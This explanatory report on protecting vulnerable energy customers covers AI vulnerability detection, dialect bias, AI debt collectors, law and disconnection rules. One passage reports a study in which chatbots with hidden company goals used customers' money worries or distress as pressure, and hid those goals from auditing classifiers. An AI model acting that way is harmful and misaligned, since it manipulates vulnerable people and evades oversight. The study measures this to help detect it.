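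*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent, built at the bank NatWest, that questions customers about suspected fraud. The agent passes customers to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line, when they show signs of vulnerability or want to end the chat. Precision and recall (the share of real cases it caught) both exceeded 90%. But the test used a set of trigger phrases, so it mainly shows that the agent recognises the kinds of statement its designers expected. Precision would also fall in ordinary use if these cases were rarer there than in the test, as with the Queensland model that predicted late bills.

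Atreya and colleagues also had a second model rate the agent's conversations. Its ratings matched those of the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on whether the agent showed empathy or might frustrate the customer. The ratings were yes-or-no, so guessing could match the experts around 50% of the time.

Hospital studies help to show how well a model can extract people's circumstances from records that describe them. In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (2025), a model extracted 23 kinds of information, such as mental health and social support, from assessments of possible liver transplant patients that were written to record these matters. Its answers matched annotations by social workers and a transplant clinician 86% of the time.

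Language-processing software does much worse when it reads ordinary medical notes and its results are checked against what patients report about themselves. In *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* (2025), it scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When it flagged financial strain, it was right 44% of the time. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026) also reports that such software missed many needs. The researchers could not tell how often the software had misread the notes and how often the notes had left the need out. Today's best models would misread less, but they can't find facts that nobody recorded, and suppliers' notes are often poor.

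The test most like choosing whom to protect comes from homelessness services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested how models compare and rank households for help. When the records gave no explicit risk information, two runs of the same model could rank the same households very differently. The rankings also had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with official vulnerability scores, and they poorly predicted whom caseworkers had helped. The scores and the caseworkers may have been wrong too, but a household's place in the queue shouldn't depend on which run it got. Newer models may be more consistent. A supplier could run its model several times on each case and send the case to a person if the results differ.

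Average accuracy can also hide high-confidence errors. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a person would miss them. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) therefore reports these errors separately and recommends human review before any use with serious consequences.

Agreement with trained staff is also a limited test, because staff may misread people unlike themselves. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a single standard of distress and argues that models should reflect the views of the people whose words they analyse.

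### Dialect, language and spelling

Several studies have found that language models judge people by how they write. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) summarises two. In one, models described speakers of African American English more negatively than speakers of standard American English, although their messages meant the same thing. In the other, models linked speakers of German dialects with traits such as being careless or uneducated.

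*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models from ten institutional and national settings on housing scenarios and found similar prejudice. The models associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and Nigerian Pidgin with "foreign". *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that emotion-detection software tends to mistake African American English for anger.

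None of these studies tested models on judging vulnerability, so the size of any effect on debt decisions is unknown. The direction of any effect is worrying, though, because a model that mistakes a frightened customer for an angry one, or a struggling customer for a careless one, is more likely to classify the customer as unwilling to pay than as unable to.

There is even less evidence about disability. The DWP acknowledges that its message tool could make errors when spelling is non-standard, which would affect people with dyslexia, among others. NatWest's agent blocks messages that aren't in English as a safeguard. A customer who speaks little English may be less able than most to protect her interests, but the agent would reject a message in her own language before looking for signs of vulnerability.

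A supplier could test for some of these faults cheaply by rewriting the same message in several dialects and spellings and checking whether the judgement changes. For example, Dawn's text should get the same judgement if the supplier adds the missing apostrophes.

### AI debt collectors

A supplier could also use AI to ask customers for the money they owe. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who were late repaying consumer loans. The study included a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cutoff that affected whether a person or an AI system called them.

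The AI system was substantially worse at getting people to repay. Handing its cases to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues point to the AI's weaker ability to extract promises from borrowers.

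The main results already appear in *Better than Human?*, a draft dated 15 February 2024, so the AI system is nearly three years old, if not older. The experiments are good evidence about that system but weak evidence about how much a current model would collect. They also measured repayment, not harm, and a borrower who broke a promise to an AI caller may have spent the money on food.

*Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same softness in negotiation, where language models conceded more than human negotiators. The researchers added planning and judging modules to correct this. Whether the concessions needed correcting depends on what the debtor could afford. If a household has £10 a week to spare, a model that settles for £10 a week has done better than a person who secures a promise of £25 a week that the household can't afford.

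### Silence, coaching and pressure

If Dawn had never sent her text, the model would have had only the supplier's records, though it might still have detected that payments stopped in March. For a household with no notes at all, the model should report that there is no evidence either way. A badly written prompt could lead it to report "no evidence of vulnerability" instead, and enforcement could then proceed against a customer who hadn't made contact, as before, but with a written assessment to justify it.

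Customers who do write may learn which words get them protection. Advice websites could publish those words, and a customer's own chatbot could put them into a persuasive letter. Some people would invent an illness, while others would learn to mention a real one. Fluent messages would then be weaker evidence of vulnerability, and a model might favour customers with good advice over those who write as Dawn does. A supplier could reduce the gain from lying by granting a short pause based on a message and checking the facts before making it permanent.

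The supplier itself might misuse what the model finds. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether chatbots use customers' troubles against them. They recorded which of two options each model recommended in 540 invented everyday decisions, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but once instructed, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

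The researchers paired each message with a control that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured targeting as

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{none}})_{\text{vulnerable}} - (e_{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{none}})_{\text{control}}$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that used the customer's stated situation as a reason or as pressure. A positive $\tau$ means that the hidden goal increased this more for vulnerable customers than for the others. Across nine open models it was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Of the 15 models tested, 12 targeted at least one of the two.

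The exceptions suggest that developers can prevent this. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. For GPT-5.4-mini, the hidden goal raised exploitation less for customers who were short of money than for the controls ($\tau$ was −6.7 points for money worries). The model advised one such customer not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

The study used single messages and did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. But a supplier that told a model to secure a £50 monthly payment would put it in much the same position when a customer had just explained why she was frightened. An outside auditor could catch some exploitative replies, since classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained identified them with 79% accuracy. The classifiers did worse when customers described their troubles in unfamiliar words, and they could barely detect whether a company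 had set a goal when the model was told to hide it.

Firms already promote detecting vulnerability partly as a way to collect more money. *The Signal Comes Before the Data* (Parande, 2026), an article from the outsourcing company Firstsource, describes a British energy supplier that raised the cash collected per call from £117 to £159 while halving complaints about its Priority Services Register. The article credits advisers who listened earlier and understood what customers could afford. That may be true, since people are more likely to keep to a plan they can afford, but the cash figure would also rise if advisers had learned which customers they could frighten into paying.

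### What the law allows

A British supplier can't leave a forced switch to prepayment entirely to a model, because Ofgem's prepayment rules require people outside the debt team to assess the case. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the second edition of its AI guidance, adds good practice but no new rules. It supports using AI to identify vulnerable customers, but warns that people who are rarely online may be poorly represented in the data. None of its examples concerns debt enforcement, but suppliers must meet their licence conditions whatever technology they use. The maximum penalty for a breach, including one caused by AI, is 10% of turnover.

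*AI Reg Lab October 2025* summarises a workshop where Ofgem and companies discussed a hypothetical chatbot that would pick out vulnerable energy customers for human help. Participants had no test results to discuss, but they worried about misclassification and wanted audit trails and a way to switch the system off.

British data protection law used to prohibit most significant decisions made entirely by computer, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the new rules apply when a decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone and no human is meaningfully involved. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

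A language model's decision to switch a meter would almost certainly qualify if nobody properly reviewed it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, lists access to essential services among the effects to consider in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For human involvement to count, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome must consider each case before the decision takes effect. A manager who spot-checked five cases from a list of 100 would not take the other 95 outside the rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO does not seem to have published a final version.

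The draft also distinguishes a system's decision from a simple rule that a person set in advance. If a program switched every smart meter to prepayment when the customer's debt was above £200 and three months old, a supplier could argue that the program had decided nothing. On that reading, the safeguards would cover a model that considered Dawn's circumstances but not a rule that ignored them. The supplier would still be breaking Ofgem's prepayment rules.

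The rules are stricter for health data. A company may not make a significant decision based even partly on such data without meaningful human involvement, unless it has the person's explicit consent or meets a narrow test involving substantial public interest. A model that read about Kai's chest would probably be using health data. Suppliers could respond by having a person review these cases properly, which would be a good result, or by removing every mention of illness before the model reads the file, which would defeat the purpose of using the model.

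The Independent reports that the DWP does not tell people that a tool scans their letters. An internal assessment concluded that they "do not need to know about their involvement". The duty to inform people about automated decisions probably doesn't apply, because the tool only refers letters to staff. A supplier that used a model only to find customers who need help might take the same view, although general data protection duties would still apply.

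The European Union's AI Act doesn't normally apply to switching a meter in a British home, but it would cover a supplier using AI on customers in Ireland, for example. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The 2026 amendments left this ban in place, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The ban probably doesn't cover switching a meter, because that doesn't in itself manipulate anyone, but it might cover a chatbot that used a customer's fear of disconnection to make her pay with money she needed for food.

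The Act also places duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review reports that the amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A program that scores whether a customer will pay for energy already used might count, since billing in arrears is a form of credit. A model that assesses whether prepayment would be safe for a sick child does not evaluate creditworthiness, and the Act's other high-risk categories don't clearly include it. The duties could therefore apply to the program used to select customers for debt collection but not to the one used to exempt vulnerable customers. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the final version may clarify whether these do.

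## Can households be protected without first deciding who is vulnerable?

A supplier that uses flags, scores or language models has to identify which households are vulnerable, and these methods work worst for customers who never reply. Some governments have instead given the same protection to every household, or to every household that owes money. A supplier can follow these rules using facts it already has, such as the date, the weather forecast or the size of a debt.

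### A ban on disconnecting any home

In 1999 Parliament banned water companies in England and Wales from cutting off homes for non-payment, and from restricting the flow of water to make people pay. The High Court had ruled in 1998 that prepayment devices which shut off a home's water automatically were an unlawful form of disconnection. Prepayment meters that automatically cut off gas or electricity remain legal.

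The water rule is easy to program:

$$a_i \ne \text{disconnect} \quad \text{for every household } i$$

Protection does not depend on the company correctly flagging a household as vulnerable. A woman who uses a dialysis machine at home keeps her water whether or not the company knows about the machine. A healthy couple who throw their bills away also keep theirs, although the company can still send debt collectors or take them to court.

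Other customers pay for the couple's water. In the 2010s, unpaid bills added roughly £15 to £20 a year to each household's water bill, or about 4% to 5%. Energy customers pay £52 a year towards debt, about 3% of a typical energy bill. A similar ban on disconnection would probably cost more in energy, because energy bills are several times larger than water bills and a household can run up a big one in a single cold winter.

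### Bans that depend on the weather

France bans suppliers from disconnecting anyone's main home between 1 November and 31 March. The ban has no income test, unlike the winter bans in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. But a ban with an end date only postpones many disconnections, and the debt grows in the meantime. In the United States, gas disconnections peak in April.

From 2020, California utilities could not disconnect a home if temperatures above 100°F (38°C) were forecast within the next 72 hours. In 2026 the state's regulator lowered the limit to 90°F (32°C), according to *California Strengthens Protections Against Disconnections During Extreme Heat*, a press release from TURN, a consumer group that had campaigned for the change. The utilities had wanted to keep the limit at 100°F.

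Linda Daniels lost her power in Newark on a day when the temperature was above 90°F. A rule against disconnections above 90°F would have kept her air conditioning and oxygen machine running that day, but a rule set at 100°F probably would not have.

A single temperature threshold also protects households more in some places than in others. In Palm Springs, the temperature passes 90°F on most days from May to October, so the new rule is nearly a summer-long ban on disconnections. In San Francisco, it will apply on a few days a year, although people there are less used to heat and fewer have air conditioning. California's regulator therefore also requires utilities to check CalHeatScore, a state tool that ranks the severity of forecast heat by area and identifies the groups most at risk.

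### A reduced supply

A French supplier can also leave the electricity on but limit how much a household uses at once. EDF, the largest supplier, stopped cutting off households for non-payment in 2022 and now limits their supply to 1 kilovolt-ampere, or about 1,000 watts, wherever the meter allows it. A typical home has a limit of around 6,000 watts. If the household goes over the lower limit, the supply trips and someone has to reset it.

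A thousand watts is enough for lights, a fridge, a phone charger and a home oxygen machine, which typically uses 300 to 600 watts. It would have kept Folole Muliaga's machine running even if nobody at the power company had known about it. But it will not run most electric heaters or kettles, and switching on a kettle by mistake would cut power to the oxygen machine too. Gas has no equivalent reduced supply, so a home with a gas boiler needs its full gas supply to stay warm.

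Suppliers may also act against more people if they can use limits, because limits seem milder than disconnection, as prepayment meters once did. France's energy ombudsman counted about a million interventions over unpaid bills in 2023, most of which limited supply rather than cutting it off. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those homes were cold.

Even France's winter ban on disconnections requires some classification. During the ban, suppliers may limit a household's power unless it receives the energy voucher, a payment for people on low incomes. A household that earns slightly too much for the voucher can therefore spend January unable to use its electric heaters.

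### A limit on the number of disconnections

California also limits the share of customers that each large utility may disconnect in a year. The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, set the limits in its *Phase I Decision Adopting Rules and Policy Changes* (2020).

| Utility | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | 4% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Southern California Edison | 8% | 6% | 4% |
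| San Diego Gas & Electric | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Southern California Gas | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The last two companies asked for a uniform 4%, which would have let them disconnect more people than before. The commission refused. It can fine a utility between $500 and $100,000 for each breach of its disconnection rules.

A cap controls how many households lose power, but the utility still chooses which ones. If it wants to recover as much money as possible, it solves

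$$\max_x \sum_i R_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le cN$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if it disconnects household $i$ and 0 otherwise, $R_i$ is the money it expects to gain, $N$ is the number of customers and $c$ is the cap. The solution is to rank households by $R_i$ and disconnect from the top until it reaches the cap. In the first section's example, the woman with the oxygen machine ranks above the careless couple, so lowering the cap would protect them before it protected her. A cap therefore works best alongside a ban for people with known medical needs, which California also has.

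The caps have had mixed results. TURN reports that the state's three main electric utilities disconnected customers more than 422,000 times in 2025, a third more than in 2024. That is nearly 4 disconnections for every 100 of their roughly 11 million residential accounts, about as many as their caps allow in total. PG&E disconnected customers only about 46,000 times in 2024, less than 1% of its accounts, so its 3.5% cap can't explain the low number. A cap set well above a company's usual rate leaves room for a sharp rise. The CPUC missed its own July 2025 deadline for a final decision on the caps and has extended them until it makes one.

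In the same ruling, the commission considered adding households with a baby under 12 months to its list of protected customers. It decided against this because utilities would have had to collect, verify and keep updating children's ages, at other customers' expense. Instead, it required utilities to offer every customer a 12-month repayment plan and banned them from disconnecting anyone who keeps up with the plan and current bills.

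The utilities objected that long payment plans fail. Southern California Edison had found that customers kept to only 1% of its four-month plans, and that they kept to plans shorter than three months more often. Customers on longer plans may have owed more to begin with, so the length may not have caused the failures. Even so, missed instalments are a weakness in the commission's solution, because a family with a baby loses its protection when it misses one.

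### Help for anyone who falls behind

The Australian state of Victoria went further in giving customers rights that don't depend on a label. Its energy regulator, the Essential Services Commission, found that retailers had been deciding who deserved help, how much to give and when to withdraw it. In *Supporting Customers, Avoiding Labels* (2016), the commission blamed this arrangement for customers' poor treatment. Since January 2019, the state's Payment Difficulty Framework has given everyone in arrears a minimum set of entitlements.

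A retailer must tell any customer who misses a bill and owes more than A$55 what help is available. If she can pay for the energy she is using now, she can have up to two years to clear the arrears. If she can't, the retailer must also offer to pause repayment of the arrears for up to six months and accept part-payment of new bills while it helps her reduce her costs. She doesn't have to prove that she is ill or poor. Alinta Energy paid A$1.125 million in penalties after the regulator alleged that it had demanded personal or financial information before helping customers.

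The regulator evaluated the results in the Essential Services Commission's *Payment difficulty framework implementation review 2022* (2022).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers receiving help, monthly average | 42,354 (2017–18) | 64,931 (2020–21) |
| Electricity disconnections in a year | 34,496 (2013–14) | 22,795 (to March 2020) |
| Average arrears when help began | A$1,161 (2018–19) | A$1,343 (2020–21) |

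The 34% fall in disconnections is weak evidence for the framework because the regulator measured it from the worst year on record, five years before the framework began. Retailers then stopped most disconnections during the pandemic, so the regulator could not tell how much of the fall was due to the new rules. The increase in customers receiving help is better evidence, but only 30% of those who left the scheme in 2020–21 had cleared their arrears, while 38% left because they had not kept up their payments. Customers had the same rights at every retailer but were not treated equally. The share who cleared their arrears ranged from 8% at one retailer to 63% at another.

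The framework also depends on customers responding to their retailer. Between January 2019 and June 2020, 56% of the customers whom retailers disconnected had received no help beforehand. In Victoria, Dawn would have been entitled to two years' grace without mentioning her husband's death, but she would still have had to respond to the retailer.

Retailers still disconnect customers who have not received help. In March 2026 they disconnected 1,383 homes, and about 60% of those customers had not previously received help, based on Essential Services Commission figures. The commission called the recent monthly figures elevated, but at March's rate retailers would disconnect about 16,600 homes a year, fewer than before the pandemic.

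Two newer rules can protect people who never reply, because a computer can apply both from the account balance. The Essential Services Commission's *New energy rules help customers get the best price, stay connected* (2025) announced that from October 2026 a retailer can't disconnect anyone who owes less than A$1,000, up from A$300. Retailers must also move customers who have been in debt for more than three months and owe more than A$1,000 to the retailer's cheapest plan.

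### What happened during the pandemic

In 2020 more than 30 American states imposed general bans on utility disconnections. In *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Kay Jowers and colleagues at Duke University compared counties as their bans began and ended, and estimated that the bans reduced Covid infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%. Disconnections can spread infection because people who lose power or water may move in with relatives, and people without water can't wash their hands.

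These estimates seem too large. Only a few percent of households lose service in a normal year, so for the estimates to be right, preventing disconnections would have to reduce infections enormously among those households and the people they meet. States also introduced the bans alongside other measures against the virus, which makes their effects hard to separate. The result is also weak evidence about an ordinary winter, when the main dangers are cold and medical equipment losing power.

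The National Energy Assistance Directors Association, which represents the officials who run state aid programmes, estimated that American households' debts to energy utilities grew from about $8 billion at the end of 2019 to $16 billion by August 2022. Disconnection bans probably account for only part of the increase, because many people had lost income, energy prices had risen, and most bans had ended well before August 2022.

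Victoria provides a better clue about how people respond when disconnection is unlikely. While retailers there were holding back from disconnecting people, average arrears stayed about the same for two years among customers on assistance who could afford their current use. Their arrears should have risen if they had stopped paying because nobody would cut them off. But the figures exclude customers who never asked for help, whom suppliers most suspect of avoiding payment.

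### Making prepaid credit last longer

Rules on disconnection do not stop a household that prepays from running out of credit. Marathe and Roald's energy-rationing program, whose objective function appears in the first section, is designed to prevent this without anyone judging how vulnerable the household is. The household ranks its own appliances, and the program schedules when each one may run.

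The program divides the money on the meter into daily budgets and gives each appliance a threshold. When the day's remaining budget falls below an appliance's threshold, the program switches that appliance off or asks someone in the home to do so. Less important appliances tend to have higher thresholds, so they tend to go off first. The program recalculates the thresholds each day from a forecast of the coming week.

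Marathe and Roald tested it in a simulation, using a month of data on four appliances in one real home. The household could afford 70% of the electricity it wanted and topped up five times.

| Appliance | Household's weight | Energy wanted | Supplied without the program | Supplied with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.48 | 41 kWh | 85% | 98% |
| Air compressor | 0.24 | 28 kWh | 43% | 24% |
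| Microwave | 0.16 | 3.6 kWh | 89% | 97% |
| Washing machine | 0.12 | 2 kWh | 95% | 100% |
| **Total** | | **74.6 kWh** | **70%** | **70%** |

Without the program, the home lost power three times in the month. With it, the home never did.

Marathe and Roald (2024), in *Energy Management for Prepaid Customers*, found a simpler method that needs only each appliance's average daily use. It ranks appliances by the value they provide for each dollar:

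$$r_k = \frac{\gamma_k}{\alpha E_k}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the household's weight for appliance $k$, $E_k$ is the energy the appliance needs over the month and $\alpha$ is the price of electricity. This version assumes the household uses every appliance a similar amount each day. The program pays for appliances in order until the money runs out. For the home in the table, the washing machine comes first because it needs so little energy, even though the household ranked it last. The microwave and refrigerator follow, and the compressor gets what is left, about a fifth of what it needs.

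The simpler method did better than no program in every test with perfect forecasts. When the researchers shuffled the days to imitate bad forecasts, it scored worse than no program on how often appliances were available in four of nine tests. But without a program, the home spent between 1 and 17 days of the month with no power at all, which that score does not fully capture. Nobody had yet tried the method in a real home, where people may ignore a message telling them to switch something off.

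The more basic objection is that the household gets 70% of the electricity it wanted either way, as the table's last row shows. The program can change which 30% the household gives up, but it can't make the home any warmer overall. It could also hide the shortage, because it switches everything off just before the credit reaches zero. A supplier that counted only self-disconnections would record none, even if the family had no lights on.

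### Who pays for unpaid bills?

When a rule lets people keep using energy without paying for it, other customers pay much of the cost. Ofgem plans to fund its Debt Relief Scheme partly through electricity standing charges, which don't depend on how much a household uses, so a pensioner who heats only one room could contribute as much as a family that heats a large house.

MPs wanted debt relief to be automatic, permanent and funded by about £4 billion of windfall profits at the companies that run the pipes and cables. Ofgem rejected the proposal in its reply, published in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Tackling the energy cost crisis* (2026). It argued that a permanent scheme would create "moral hazard", because some households might arrange their finances to stay eligible. It has also promised to make sure protections "do not create a means to avoid paying energy bills".

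The trade body Energy UK thinks some people who could pay their energy bills already "free ride" on protections meant for others, because energy debts carry no interest and disconnection is very unlikely. It points out that failed direct debits have risen much faster for energy than for water, loans or mortgages, and that energy arrears grew as the share of homes on prepayment fell from 15% to 12%.

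Some of this behaviour is a sensible response to having too little money. Suppose a family is £100 short every month. If it misses a loan payment, it pays interest and may lose access to credit. An unpaid energy bill costs nothing extra for now. The family will therefore leave the energy bill unpaid, and to the supplier it will look like a customer who pays everyone else and has chosen not to pay for energy.

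National Energy Action, a fuel poverty charity, replied to Ofgem that the risk of people withholding payment in the hope of debt relief was "likely overstated". In its experience, people in energy debt can't afford to pay, and the debt causes them great distress. It describes a woman with asthma and lung disease who built up £1,200 of debt in six months while rationing her heating. Her supplier pressed her to accept prepayment even though she was on the Priority Services Register. But the charity's evidence comes from people who seek its help, which those who could easily pay have no reason to do.

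The comparison with water supports the charity's argument more than Energy UK's. Water companies can't disconnect homes, so if weak enforcement were the main cause of unpaid bills, water debt should have grown at least as fast as energy debt. Energy prices rose much more than water prices, and poorer customers can get up to 40% off their water bills, while the Warm Home Discount is worth about 6% of a typical energy bill after subtracting what households pay towards it. Both differences suggest that affordability is a large part of the problem.

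Baringa's estimate that three quarters of indebted households are financially vulnerable also supports the charity, since it leaves at most a quarter who could probably pay without much hardship. According to Citizens Advice, even suppliers describe those misusing the prepayment rules as a small minority. But if a quarter of the £3.6 billion owed without a repayment plan belonged to people who could pay and never did, the loss would be £900 million, or about £32 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households. This would be a one-off cost for debts that built up over several years. The estimate is probably too high, because Baringa's figure is a share of households rather than of debt, and some of these people will eventually pay.

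Ofgem could test the free-riding claim more directly by using its own age limits. Families whose youngest child is 22 months old are much like those whose youngest is 26 months old, but suppliers can't force the first group onto prepayment. If protection encourages people to stop paying, arrears should grow faster in the first group. Suppliers would need children's accurate dates of birth, and parents would have to know about the rule for it to affect what they pay.

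### The judgements that remain

Even if nobody could lose their supply, officials would still have to decide whose debts to cancel, and Ofgem has chosen to use benefit records for most of these decisions. Retailers in Victoria have to work out whether customers can afford the energy they are using now, because customers who can't afford it get more help. In the other states, the AER's *Review of payment difficulty protections in the NECF* (2025), which covers the national customer rules, proposed 13 improvements, including making it easier to identify who should be receiving help.

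Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and California's 90°F and 4%, Victoria's A$1,000 and France's 1,000 watts all determine who is protected, just as an age limit of two does. Thresholds are easier to check than a judgement about a person, and customers can see when a company breaks them. But they can also favour some groups indirectly. For example, a minimum debt of A$1,000 protects a single person in a small flat for longer than a large family in a draughty house, because the family's debt grows faster.

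Suppliers still have to decide whom to visit first, and can use their registers, meter alerts and scores to do so. Suppose a supplier has 500 customers who don't answer and can visit 50 a week. If its program wrongly puts Dawn 400th on the list, she will wait eight weeks for a visit. Under a general ban on disconnection and forced prepayment, her heating would stay available during those weeks while her debt grew. Under the present rules, the supplier could have switched her meter to prepayment before anyone discovered the mistake.
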